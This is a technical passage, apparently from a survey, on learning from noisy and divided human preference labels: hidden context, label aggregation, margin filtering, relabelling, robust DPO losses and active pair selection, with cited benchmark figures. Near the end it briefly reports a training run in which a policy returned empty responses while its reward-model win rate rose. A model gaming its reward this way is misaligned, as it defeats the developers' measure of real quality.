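In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as the labeller's identity or instructions. They prove that a single reward model fitted to data with hidden context ranks responses by *Borda count*, each response's average win rate against the alternatives. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, all pairs are compared equally often and the model can give each response any score.

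This follows from Kim and colleagues' update rule, which stops changing a response's reward once its predicted win rate matches its actual one. A response that wins more often therefore ends up with a higher reward, whatever the reason for the conflicting labels. If a developer draws both responses independently from one model, the reward depends on the win rate against that model's typical output, so the choice of sampler can affect whose preferences prevail.

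Suppose 60 per cent of people find response X slightly better than Y, by 1 point on some scale of benefit, and 40 per cent find Y better by 10 points. Everyone always picks the response they prefer. X wins 60 per cent of comparisons, so its fitted reward is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, above Y's. But Y is better on average, by

0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 points per person

The learned margin would be 0.41 whether the minority preferred its choice by a tenth of a point or by 100 points. It would also be 0.41 if there were no groups and every person wavered between X and Y. The fitted reward doesn't capture how strong the preferences are or that two groups exist. With β below 1, DPO widens the split, as in the earlier 60–40 example.

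Inconsistent answers can partly show how strong people's preferences are. If each person's choices followed the Bradley–Terry model, people with the 1-point preference would pick X only 73 per cent of the time, while the others would almost always pick Y. X's share would drop to 44 per cent, and the reward would be higher for Y. Asking everyone repeatedly and keeping only each person's usual answer would restore the 60–40 split in favour of X. But inconsistency is an unreliable measure of preference strength, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

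A third response can reverse the order. Suppose the majority ranks X first, Y second and Z third, and the minority ranks Y first, Z second and X third. X beats each of the others by 60 to 40, so its average win rate is 60 per cent. Y's is 70 per cent, because everyone prefers Y to Z. The fitted reward puts Y about 0.3 above X and so predicts that 58 per cent of people prefer Y to X, when only 40 per cent do. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known weakness of Borda counts, which can pass over an option that wins every head-to-head vote. Borda counts also reward people for misreporting their preferences. If the majority claimed to prefer Z to Y, Y's average would fall to 40 per cent and X would come first.

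The instructions given to labellers can also be hidden context. In Anthropic's HH dataset, some labellers were asked to judge helpfulness and others harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of safe and unsafe responses to jailbreak prompts. A model trained on the helpfulness labels scored the unsafe response higher 52.4 per cent of the time, compared with 3.7 per cent for one trained on the harmlessness labels and 25.1 per cent for one trained on both.

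Distributional preference learning predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. The developer can then rank responses by the bottom of the range, which penalises those that do badly by either criterion. In one version, ranking this way lowered the preference for unsafe responses to 13.4 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness pairs was 66.2 per cent, compared with 68.2 per cent for the standard model trained on both sets.

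### Ways to combine the labels

The table compares three simple methods with three labellers per pair. In the first case, everyone has the same preference, but a fifth of the labels are mistakes. In the second, each person's preference is stable, but people are split 60–40 in favour of X.

| Method | Slips: correct labels | Real split: labels for X | Real split: learned margin |
|---|---|---|---|
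| Keep every label | 80% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Take the majority vote | 90% | 65% | 0.61 |
| Keep only unanimous pairs | 98% | 77% | 1.22 |

Majority voting and discarding divided pairs both remove accidental errors, but both also exaggerate the larger group's lead when labellers really disagree. Discarding divided pairs triples the margin here, because three random labellers are more likely to all choose X than to all choose Y.

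Discarding examples on which reviewers disagree can still be reasonable when the model should act only in clear cases. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) used this approach to teach conversational characters when to add an image to a chat, keeping only examples on which reviewers agreed that an image was appropriate and that the instructions for generating it were good. For general conversation, dropping every divided pair would remove much of the evidence about length and format, and the policy would still have to choose both.

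Keeping every label preserves the proportion of annotators who preferred each response, and some losses can use these proportions directly as soft labels. But as the MultiPref results show, an ordinary reward model may not learn where people disagree. Zhang and colleagues had more success with a model that predicts a mean and a variance for each response. Given one pair that annotators disagreed on and one they agreed on, it identified the disagreement 62 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for the standard model trained on all labels and 50 per cent for guessing. It predicted preferences about as accurately as the standard model. The improvement is too small for the model to replace a second human opinion.

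Modelling annotators separately works only if their differences are stable. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied four people who judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained their answers. A classifier identified the annotator 57 per cent of the time from a single annotation and 96 per cent of the time from the average of 50. Individual habits therefore exist but are hard to detect from a few labels. Some of these habits may be writing style, which has no bearing on preferences.

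Evidence from actual preference labels is less encouraging. For *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 4,200 judgements from 32 trained annotators, who could choose either response or "neutral". Language models then predicted each annotator's new judgements from a few of their past ones. Accuracy on helpfulness was 51.5 per cent with the annotator's own examples and 47.1 per cent with someone else's; on harmlessness, the figures were 47.7 and 45.0 per cent. But the method was not significantly more accurate than always predicting the annotator's most frequent label. When an annotator disagreed with the majority, it predicted their answer correctly 36 to 37 per cent of the time, little better than guessing among three options.

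Among the ten people who did both tasks, those who often chose "neutral" on helpfulness also tended to do so on harmlessness, with a correlation of 0.73. Some apparent disagreement may therefore come from differences in how readily people commit to a choice.

### One standard or several

A shared standard makes a model predictable, and a model with no information about its user has to follow some standard. Questions of fact also have answers that don't depend on taste. The standard needn't be the majority's view. Zhang and colleagues mention policies such as refusing if any user thinks the model should, or asking for clarification when a request is ambiguous. A developer who personalises a model instead has to be sure that users have stable preferences to learn, and the repeat tests cast doubt on that.

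The argument for preserving variation is strongest when a small group has much more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grants less. This spares the majority a minor annoyance but may deprive a poorer student of the chance to afford college. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) makes the same case for style, arguing that if 60 per cent of people like direct answers and 40 per cent want caveats, one averaged model serves the second group badly every time.

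A developer doesn't need a model of each person to handle much of this variation. Pairs that divide labellers often differ in length, format or technical level, and a user can state a preference about any of these. If the prompt includes the preference ("keep it short"), the context is no longer hidden and labellers have less reason to disagree. A shared standard is easier to defend for accuracy and serious safety risks, where satisfying one user's taste could mislead that user or harm someone else.

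### Auditing a sample of divided pairs

An audit can't reliably diagnose one pair at a time. Saravanan and colleagues' simulations used 512 ordinary labels per pair, plus repeats and labels with a "no preference" option. A developer can instead pool pairs of the same kind and estimate the main cause for each group.

1. Draw about 200 divided pairs and 100 agreed ones for comparison. Group them by what differs between the responses, such as length, format, factual content or refusal.

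2. Have three people judge every pair twice, at least several days apart, with the earlier answers hidden and the response order swapped. They should pick a response each time, mark whether the two are about equal and give a one-line reason. Leave the original labels out of the calculations, because their conflict is why the divided pairs are in the sample. For 300 pairs this takes 1,800 judgements, so a small project may want to start with fewer.

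3. Set aside pairs that most people mark as about equal. These are near-ties, and the developer can drop them or record them as ties.

4. For each remaining group, compare disagreement between people with people's disagreement with themselves. If two people disagree on 40 per cent of pairs and individuals contradict themselves on 36 per cent, most of the conflict is instability. More labels or better working conditions may help. If individuals contradict themselves on only 10 per cent, the differences are mostly stable.

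5. Where differences are stable, read the reasons and ask a few labellers to explain the criterion in their own words. If their readings differ, rewrite the instructions and have new people label 50 of the pairs under the old version and the same 50 under the new one. A clear fall in disagreement points to the instructions as the cause.

6. Before removing an inconsistent labeller, recompute the majority labels without that person. If many verdicts change in the same direction, the removal would change the standard as well as the noise, and somebody should decide whether that is acceptable.

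7. For stable differences that survive clearer instructions, choose a policy for each group of pairs and write it down. The developer might set one rule for safety refusals, add the user's stated preference to prompts where length is the issue, and keep the individual labels everywhere else so that a later team can make a different choice.

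## Filtering, relabelling and robust training losses

A developer who suspects that many labels are wrong can drop the doubtful pairs, relabel them, or keep every pair and train with a loss that allows for errors. Dropping and relabelling require a way to find the errors, usually a reward model, which also makes mistakes.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and a reward model orders 80 per cent of the pairs correctly, with mistakes independent of the labellers'. It disagrees with 160 of the wrong labels and 160 of the correct ones. Dropping those 320 pairs leaves 680, of which 40 have wrong labels, so the flip rate falls from 20 to about 6 per cent. Reversing the 320 labels instead corrects 160 but makes another 160 wrong, so the flip rate stays at 20 per cent. Reversal helps only if more than half of the reversed labels were wrong, so it needs a better reward model than dropping does.

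### Filtering by margin

*Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) recommends keeping only the pairs with the largest margins. Label noise shrinks the margins that a model learns, and the researchers argue that this selection widens them again. A measured margin is the true quality gap plus an error, and pairs with the largest measured margins tend to have positive errors. If true gaps and errors are both normally distributed around zero with the same spread, pairs with a measured margin of 3 have an average true gap of only 1.5. These pairs seldom have wrong labels, but their measured margins overstate the quality gap, which inflates the learned margins. This inflation may not cancel out the shrinkage from label noise. If the model can separate all the selected pairs, its margins keep growing, so the researchers consider regularisation or early stopping essential.

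Their method, BeeS, combines two margins. An existing reward model supplies the external margin. For the implicit margin, the team trains a small model by DPO on 2,000 random pairs and uses its log-ratios. On UltraFeedback the two margins were only weakly correlated, and many pairs with a large margin by one measure had a strongly negative one by the other. BeeS converts each margin into a probability that the label is right, which rises in a straight line from 0 at a lower limit to 1 at an upper limit. It then combines the two probabilities, p₁ and p₂:

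p₁p₂ / [p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)]

Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 combine to give 0.97, while 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.79. A zero from one source puts the pair at the bottom of the ranking even if the other source gives 0.99. The formula assumes the sources' errors are independent. Implicit margins from models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters were strongly correlated, so using both would count much of the same evidence twice.

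The team trained Llama-3.2-3B on 2,000 pairs selected in different ways from each of three datasets. The table shows win rates in per cent, as judged by GPT-4.

| Training pairs | Reddit summaries | HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Largest external margins | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| Largest implicit margins | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
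| Highest combined probability | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |

Each single margin did worse than random selection on one dataset, while the combination did well on all three. On the summaries, training on randomly selected pairs beat training on the full dataset, so part of the gain there may come from shorter training instead of cleaner labels.

In a larger test, Deng and colleagues selected 6,000 pairs, about 10 per cent of UltraFeedback or of a version with responses from newer models. Across seven combinations of model and dataset, training on the selected pairs gave length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores 0.2 to 8.0 points higher than training on the full data. Mistral-7B gained most, from 18.0 to 26.0 per cent, and the largest model, Qwen 2.5 14B, gained least. Shorter training can't explain all of the improvement, because Llama-3-8B scored 12.3 per cent with random pairs, 17.3 with the full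 dataset and 19.5 with selected pairs.

The training loss doesn't show whether a filter has picked good pairs. It fell as quickly on the pairs with the most negative margins as on those with the most positive margins, but training on the negative-margin pairs produced much worse policies.

### Filtering by the reference model

Diwan, Ergen and colleagues (2025), in *Clear Preferences Leave Traces*, avoid the reward model altogether. They divide the log-probability that the reference model gives each response by the response's length in tokens, and keep a pair if the two results differ by at least a threshold δ:

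| log π₀(y⁺|x) / length of y⁺ − log π₀(y⁻|x) / length of y⁻ | ≥ δ

If one response has a log-probability of −120 over 100 tokens and the other −150 over 60 tokens, the averages are −1.2 and −2.5. The difference is 1.3, so the pair passes at δ = 1.

The filter doesn't depend on which response has the higher likelihood under the reference model. On UltraFeedback, pairs with a larger difference also had a larger gap between their GPT-4 scores, even when the rejected response was more likely. The filter therefore selects clear pairs without identifying the better response, and a pair with a reversed label passes as easily as a correctly labelled one. If flips are equally likely on every pair, the filter leaves the flip rate unchanged. It reduces the flip rate only if labellers make mistakes more often on close pairs, as they probably do.

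Training on the filtered pairs raised scores on MT-Bench, which run from 1 to 10. Mistral-7B scored 6.96 with all the data and 7.13 with 70 per cent of it, but only 6.97 with 48 per cent. Two Llama models improved by 0.14 and 0.40 at their best thresholds. Diwan and colleagues found no single threshold that suited every model. Scores improved most in coding, maths and reasoning. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so the smaller gains may be due to chance.

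### What filtering removes along with the noise

In the opening example, the filter discarded 160 correct pairs that the reward model got wrong, and these pairs contained the evidence against its biases. Suppose all 1,000 labels in another dataset are correct, and the longer response is better in half of the pairs. A reward model that favours length might reject 10 per cent of the pairs where the longer response is better and 30 per cent of those where the shorter one is. This leaves 450 pairs that favour the longer response and 350 that favour the shorter one. All the remaining labels are correct, but a policy trained on them will learn to write longer answers.

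Margin filters also remove close pairs, which a strong policy may need to learn finer distinctions, and pairs on which people's tastes differ. A whole topic can disappear if the reward model scores all its answers similarly. A developer can check for this by comparing the mix of topics, lengths and refusals before and after filtering. If one category has shrunk sharply, the developer can rank pairs within each category and keep the same share of each.

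### Sending doubtful pairs to people

Relabelling keeps the prompts that a filter would discard. RLTHF, the method by Xu and colleagues that combines AI labels with a few human ones, works as follows:

1. A language model labels every pair, and the team trains a reward model on these labels.
2. The team ranks the pairs by the margin that the reward model gives in favour of the recorded label. Labels near the top are mostly correct, while those near the bottom conflict with what the reward model has learned from the rest.
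3. The team reverses the labels at the very bottom automatically. People label the pairs just above them.
4. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels that look safest. At first the team leaves out a wide band of doubtful pairs, then narrows it as the labels improve.
5. After several rounds on a quarter of the data, the last reward model labels the whole dataset for DPO.

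With GPT-4o as the first labeller and human labels for 6 per cent of the HH pairs, the reward model's accuracy rose from 74.7 to 89.6 per cent. On Reddit summaries, it rose from 78.8 to 88.0 per cent with 7 per cent human labels. DPO on the resulting HH labels gave a win rate of 58.1 per cent against the fine-tuned starting model, compared with 49.2 per cent for AI labels and 52.5 per cent when people labelled the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

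The improvement depended on the human labels. In an ablation, five rounds of the same procedure without them raised accuracy on HH from 75.0 to only 75.7 per cent, compared with 87.7 per cent when they were included. Adding human labels but neither repeating them nor leaving out doubtful pairs gave 75.8 per cent, presumably because the wrong AI labels outweighed the few corrections.

Xu and colleagues took the "human" labels in these experiments from existing datasets, after using a reward model to reverse many of them. The reversals probably made the labels more consistent and easier for another reward model to learn, so a project with new annotators may need more than 6 or 7 per cent.

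### Reversing labels automatically

The team trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then reversed every label where the model scored the rejected response above the chosen one. This changed 25 per cent of the labels in HH and 20 per cent of those for summaries. They then ran DPO on both the original and the altered labels. With the altered labels, the win rate against the starting model rose from 51.0 to 55.7 per cent on HH and from 59.4 to 60.2 per cent on summaries. With about 4,000 test prompts per dataset, the gain on HH is too large to be chance, but the gain on summaries isn't.

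The gain on HH may have come from replacing the dataset's two conflicting standards, helpfulness and harmlessness, with one that DPO could learn more easily, so it doesn't prove that most of the reversed labels were wrong. The share of labels reversed is also slightly higher than the flip rate of 13 to 22 per cent implied by labeller agreement on other datasets. If HH has a similar flip rate, the reward model must have reversed some correct labels.

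Automatic reversal can also turn a weak bias into a uniform one. Suppose the longer response won in 600 of 1,000 pairs, and the reward model has learned little except to prefer longer responses. It gives the other 400 pairs a negative margin, and reversing them makes the longer response the winner in all 1,000. A new reward model trained on these labels would have nearly perfect accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset, because the reversals removed all the counterexamples.

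Before accepting automatic label reversals, the developer can have people judge a random sample of the reversed pairs without seeing either label. If people agree with the original label in half the cases or more, reversing does not improve the labels. The developer should also check whether most of the reversals favour longer answers, one writing style or refusals.

### Conservative and robust DPO

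Robust losses leave the dataset alone and change how strongly each pair affects the policy. Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in 2023. If m is the policy's margin in favour of the recorded label and ε is the assumed flip rate, its loss is

−(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m)

This is the average of the ordinary DPO loss for the recorded label and for its reverse, weighted by how likely each is to be correct. Robust DPO (rDPO), by Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, subtracts the second part instead of adding it:

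[−(1 − ε) log σ(m) + ε log σ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

The rDPO loss on a single pair can be far from the loss on the correct label, but its average over random label flips equals that loss.

Suppose the policy has a margin of 2.2 in favour of the better response, and ε is 0.2. The table shows how strongly a pair pushes that margin up or down, before multiplying by β. The average assumes that correct labels always favour the better response. The last column instead assumes a true preference of 90 to 10, and gives the margin at which training would stop with unlimited data.

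| Loss | Correct label | Flipped label | Average at 20% flips | Final margin for a 90–10 preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.10 | −0.90 | −0.10 | 1.05 |
| cDPO | −0.10 | −0.70 | −0.22 | 0.59 |
| rDPO | +0.43 | −1.23 | +0.10 | 2.20 |

The gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the margin m has magnitude σ(−m), which is 0.10 here. It is small because the policy already agrees with the label, but it stays above zero because a wider margin always lowers the loss.

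cDPO subtracts ε, which makes the push −0.10. A label with an 80 per cent chance of being right justifies a margin of only ln 4, or 1.39, so cDPO narrows any wider margin, even on a correctly labelled pair. This limits the damage from memorisation. If a network memorises a flipped pair, DPO keeps increasing the margin in the wrong direction, while cDPO stops at 1.39. But cDPO doesn't undo the shrinkage that noise causes. The recorded labels have already pulled the preference towards an even split, and cDPO pulls it further.

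rDPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε), or 0.33, to DPO's push. This makes flipped pairs push harder in the wrong direction too, but they are the minority. On average, the extra push from correct pairs outweighs that from flipped ones, leaving +0.10, exactly what DPO would give with clean labels.

The correction makes training less stable. The push from a recorded label never falls below 0.33, or below 2 at ε = 0.4, so a network that memorises individual pairs keeps widening their margins, including those of flipped pairs. The proof for rDPO avoids this problem by limiting how large the margins can get. A developer using rDPO should therefore make few passes through the data and watch for margins that keep growing.

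### Flip rates that differ between pairs

A gentler correction uses the probability of the recorded label directly:

−log[(1 − ε) σ(m) + ε σ(−m)]

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues reject this loss because it doesn't average out to the clean DPO loss. But with the right ε and unlimited data, its minimum is at the correct margin, 2.20 in the example, and its gradient shrinks as margins grow.

Flipping-aware DPO, proposed in 2025, also models the flip explicitly, but gives each pair its own flip probability, which it estimates from the pair's features and updates along with the policy. This suits real judges better than a single rate, because judges make more mistakes on some kinds of pair than on others. However, as with divided votes, the labels alone can't distinguish flips from mixed preferences, so any method that estimates flip rates must either assume something about what errors look like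 or use outside evidence such as repeated labels.

Unbiased alignment, the 2026 method by Wang and colleagues for reward models and DPO, can in theory also handle flip rates that vary by prompt.

### Giving less weight to suspicious pairs

Dr. DPO, by Wu and colleagues, doesn't need a flip rate. It multiplies each pair's usual push by a weight proportional to

σ(m)^(1/β′)

where β′ is a new setting, usually 1, and the weights average one over a batch. A pair whose label contradicts the policy gets a low weight. With a margin of 2.2 in favour of the better response, DPO gives a flipped pair nine times as much influence as a correct one, 0.90 against 0.10. At β′ = 1, Dr. DPO multiplies these by weights in the ratio of 0.10 to 0.90, so the two have equal influence and the majority prevails.

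A large β′ makes Dr. DPO behave like DPO. With unlimited data and a separate margin for each pair of responses, a β′ of 2 doubles DPO's final margin. At the default of 1, the margin grows without limit in favour of whichever response gets most of the labels. This corrects for noise when one response is clearly better, but it would also turn a genuine 60–40 split in preferences into certainty.

The weights can also preserve the policy's own mistakes. If the policy has a margin of 4 in the wrong direction, DPO gives a correct label a push of 0.98. Dr. DPO's extra factor, before rescaling, reduces this to about 0.02. The same risk applies to the high-loss pairs that *CompassDPO* (2026) is concerned with, because a method that automatically discounted them could discard useful pairs along with mislabelled ones.

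### Training with soft labels

If several people label a pair, or a judge outputs probabilities, the developer can record the strength of the preference as a soft label, p̂, between 0.5 and 1. cDPO can use p̂ in place of 1 − ε. Training then widens or narrows the margin until the predicted preference probability matches p̂.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* proposes GDPO, which multiplies the margin inside the DPO loss by 2p̂ − 1. The push becomes

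(2p̂ − 1) · σ(−(2p̂ − 1)m)

At the start of training, when m is zero, this equals cDPO's push. Once the margin reaches 2.2, cDPO pushes it down by 0.35 for a near-tie with p̂ at 0.55, while GDPO pushes it up by 0.04. For a clear preference with p̂ at 0.95, both push it up, cDPO by 0.05 and GDPO by 0.11. GDPO therefore works much like a gradual filter, learning mainly from clear pairs and very little from close ones. The paper recommends a larger β than for DPO, to make up for the smaller margins inside the loss.

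The paper tests the losses on a toy problem with 100 actions, where the reward rises steadily from one end to the other. The training data had two peaks, one among low-reward actions. cDPO reproduced the preference probabilities accurately, so its policy kept its highest peak among those low-reward actions. DPO and GDPO moved more probability to high-reward actions. The paper treats this as a weakness of cDPO, because a model that always picks its most likely output would choose badly. A developer who wants to preserve a real division of opinion may prefer cDPO's accuracy, since GDPO keeps widening the majority's margin.

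### How the losses compare under random flips

The table combines results from two teams. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues measured the average reward of positive film reviews with 40 per cent of labels flipped. For the PPO column, they used each loss to train a reward model. Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on HH, and their columns show percentages.

| Loss | Film reviews, direct training | Film reviews, PPO | HH accuracy, no added flips | HH accuracy, 40% flips | HH win rate, no added flips | HH win rate, 40% flips |
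|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO or ordinary reward model | 0.88 | 0.78 | 63.6 | 55.2 | 54.4 | 49.0 |
| cDPO or its reward-model version | 0.83 | 0.87 | 63.5 | 55.3 | 51.5 | 45.7 |
| rDPO or its reward-model version | 0.99 | 0.94 | 64.4 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 53.5 |
| Dr. DPO | – | – | 66.2 | 58.8 | 56.7 | 61.7 |

Each team's own method performed best in its own tests, so the results for other teams' methods are more informative. Both teams found that cDPO was no better than DPO for direct training, apart from negligible differences in accuracy, and that rDPO beat DPO when many labels were flipped, although its lead was much smaller when a competing team ran the test. The conservative loss did help in the PPO column. PPO needs a reward model that ranks new responses correctly, and preventing memorisation may matter more for that than restoring the size of the margins.

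Dr. DPO's win rate on HH was five points higher with 40 per cent of labels flipped than with none, even though its accuracy fell by more than seven points. Wrong labels shouldn't improve a policy, so chance or a change in style probably accounts for part of its lead.

IPO, the fixed-target loss used in the online training experiments, did worse than DPO on film reviews, at 0.82. But on HH with 30 per cent of labels flipped, its accuracy was 61.5 per cent, above both DPO (58.5) and rDPO (60.6). So the ranking depends on both the task and who runs the test.

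All these tests flipped labels uniformly, which is the kind of noise rDPO assumes. Errors tied to content can make its correction harmful. In the earlier example of a judge who reversed two-thirds of the labels on medical questions, DPO learns a margin of −0.55 for a 90–10 preference. rDPO, with ε set to the overall flip rate of 0.2, learns −0.96, because it assumes the majority is correct and that noise has weakened it. It also applies the correction to all the other questions, where the labels are clean.

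### When the assumed flip rate is wrong

Developers rarely know the flip rate, and rDPO is much more sensitive to guesses that are too high than to guesses that are too low. If a share q of the recorded labels favours a response and the developer assumes a flip rate of ε, rDPO settles where

σ(m) = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

For a 90–10 preference and a true flip rate of 0.2, q is 0.74 and the correct margin is 2.20.

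| Assumed flip rate | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final margin | 1.05 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 3.89 | No limit |

Underestimating the noise rate still improves on plain DPO. An overestimate of 0.3 gives a target probability of 1.1, which no margin can produce, so the margin keeps growing until training stops. With cDPO, an overestimate only makes the margins smaller.

On HH, where the true flip rate is unknown, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.4 and got the best held-out accuracy with 0.1. With Llama-2-7B and no added flips, rDPO at that value improved the win rate over the starting model by 51.2 per cent, compared with 45.8 for DPO and 39.2 for cDPO. Accuracy depends only on the order of two responses, so it can't show when a margin is in the right direction but far too wide. A developer choosing a flip rate should compare win rates as well.

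Held-out labels can also rule out assumed flip rates that are too high. If labels are flipped uniformly at rate ε, even a perfect model disagrees with a share ε of them, and a model that is right more often than not disagrees with at least that many. Suppose the policy's ranking contradicts 12 per cent of the labels on the held-out pairs that it separates most clearly. The flip rate is then unlikely to be much above 0.12, so an assumed rate of 0.1 is safer than 0.2.

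## Spending a limited labelling budget

Filters and robust losses work on labels a developer has already paid for. When people supply the labels, the developer can also save money by choosing which pairs to label. Twenty candidates for one prompt form 190 possible pairs, and at the earlier price of 67 cents per human label, comparing all of them would cost $127. Active learning uses the labels collected so far to decide which pairs to label next.

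### Three ways to pick a pair

Most active methods need a scorer that predicts each response's reward and how far off the prediction might be. A common design trains many small reward models on the same labels. Their average is the prediction and their spread is the uncertainty. Suppose the scorer gives these figures for four candidates:

| Response | Predicted reward | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
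| P | 2.0 | 1.8 to 2.2 |
| Q | 1.8 | 1.6 to 2.0 |
| R | 0.5 | −1.0 to 2.0 |
| S | −1.5 | −2.0 to −1.0 |

Selection by uncertainty picks Q and R. Depending on their true rewards, Q could beat R from 40 to 95 per cent of the time, a wider range than for any other pair. Selection by likely best response usually picks P and Q. Selection by predicted quality gap picks P and S, whose rewards could differ by as much as 4.2.

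Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information a label gives about the margin is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that one response wins. This is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 for a 90–10 preference, so *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends requesting labels for near-ties. However, two responses can be nearly tied even when the scorer's estimates of their rewards have little uncertainty, as with P and Q.

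Searching for the best response comes from research on duelling bandits, where a system learns by repeatedly comparing two options. If every comparison shows real users two answers, a poor answer gives them a worse experience, so the system should soon stop showing it. Selecting pairs by the gap between their responses follows from the delta learning hypothesis, which is that a policy learns from the difference between the two responses.

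### Nine methods on the same prompts

Melikidze and colleagues compared nine selection methods in their ActiveUltraFeedback pipeline. Thirty open-weight models each wrote one response to every UltraFeedback prompt. The scorer was a set of 20 small networks on top of a frozen language model, and the team retrained the networks after every 64 prompts. An AI judge supplied the labels.

Four methods did not use the scorer. One picked two responses at random. MaxMin paired the best of all 30 responses with the worst. The UltraFeedback rule paired the best of four with a random one of the other three. The fourth method always preferred Qwen 3 32B to Qwen 3 0.6B, without using the judge. Of the other methods, InfoMax selected for uncertainty, DTS and MaxMinLCB for the best responses, and the team's own methods, DRTS and DeltaUCB, for wide gaps. DeltaUCB used the top of one range and the bottom of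 the other, as in the example of P and S. DRTS drew random values from the ranges and took the highest and the lowest.

The team trained the Tülu 3 SFT model on each dataset, once by DPO and once as a reward model. The policy gain is the average improvement on four benchmarks, from a starting score of 0.506. The reward-model gain is the improvement on RewardBench 2, from 0.290. The judge scores responses from 1 to 5.

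| Method | Responses judged per prompt | Chosen score | Rejected score | Policy gain | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| UltraFeedback rule | 4 | 4.75 | 3.81 | 0.036 | 0.287 |
| MaxMin | 30 | 4.93 | 1.61 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| Qwen 32B over 0.6B | 0 | 4.55 | 2.92 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| InfoMax (uncertainty) | 2 | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DTS (likely best) | 2 | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
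| MaxMinLCB (likely best) | 2 | 4.86 | 4.68 | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| DRTS (gap) | 2 | 4.75 | 1.97 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB (gap) | 2 | 4.71 | 2.11 | 0.120 | 0.339 |

The methods that looked for the best response did worse than random selection because they found excellent responses. With DTS, the rejected response was nearly as good as the chosen one, and the average gap was 0.27 points, compared with 0.96 for random pairs. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, a wider gap helped until it reached about 0.55 on a similar scale, although their judge was a different model.

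InfoMax failed because it kept picking small models, whose scores were erratic. The large models reliably earned high scores, so the scorer's uncertainty about them was low. As a result of favouring small models, InfoMax produced chosen responses that were barely better than the rejected responses under random selection. This did not harm the reward model, which has to recognise bad answers as well as good ones.

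The fixed Qwen pair gave the best policy and by far the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor reward model to a lack of diversity. A reward model trained on only two models' responses can learn to tell the two apart without learning much about quality in general.

Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by gap-seeking beat policies trained on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models improved more slowly and needed about 40,000 gap-seeking pairs to match those trained on the original UltraFeedback data.

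The size of the gains in the table is less certain than it looks. Much of the policy gain comes from AlpacaEval 2. On the other three benchmarks, the average policy gain was 0.036 for random pairs, 0.077 for the Qwen pair and 0.067 for DeltaUCB. The team also tuned the active methods on the same benchmarks, trying 12 combinations of settings for each, which favours them over methods with nothing to tune. When they repeated DeltaUCB with five random seeds, its average policy gain was 0.101, still twice that of random selection, but its reward-model gain fell to 0.282, about the same as the 0.278 from the single random run.

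The advantage of DeltaUCB and DRTS over random pairs also depended on the loss. With IPO, random selection gained 0.123, DeltaUCB 0.126 and DRTS 0.158. With SimPO, a relative of DPO that adjusts for response length, the gains were 0.166, 0.175 and 0.181.

The scorer also relied on a frozen Skywork reward model, a language model already trained on a large preference dataset. A developer in a specialised field with no such model would start with much poorer predictions.

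### When random selection does as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection in online DPO, where the policy generates its own candidate responses throughout training. The selector first picks the prompts with the highest entropy, where the policy's responses are least predictable. Among these, it picks the response pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. The paper compared this method with picking pairs at random, using the same number of labels for each.

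They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The labels came from three reward models of varying quality and three sizes of GPT-5. They ran every setting with three random seeds and measured the win rate against the fine-tuned starting model, using the judge that had supplied the labels. The table shows every comparison on harmlessness and general instructions that a GPT-5 model judged.

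| Task | Judge | Policy | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| General instructions | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| General instructions | GPT-5-nano | Qwen2.5-7B | 53.4% | 49.1% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |

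Random selection won all six comparisons. Results were mixed when reward models were the judges, and several runs collapsed. In one, Gemma-2B eventually returned empty responses to all 16 test prompts, while its win rate according to the reward model rose above 70 per cent.

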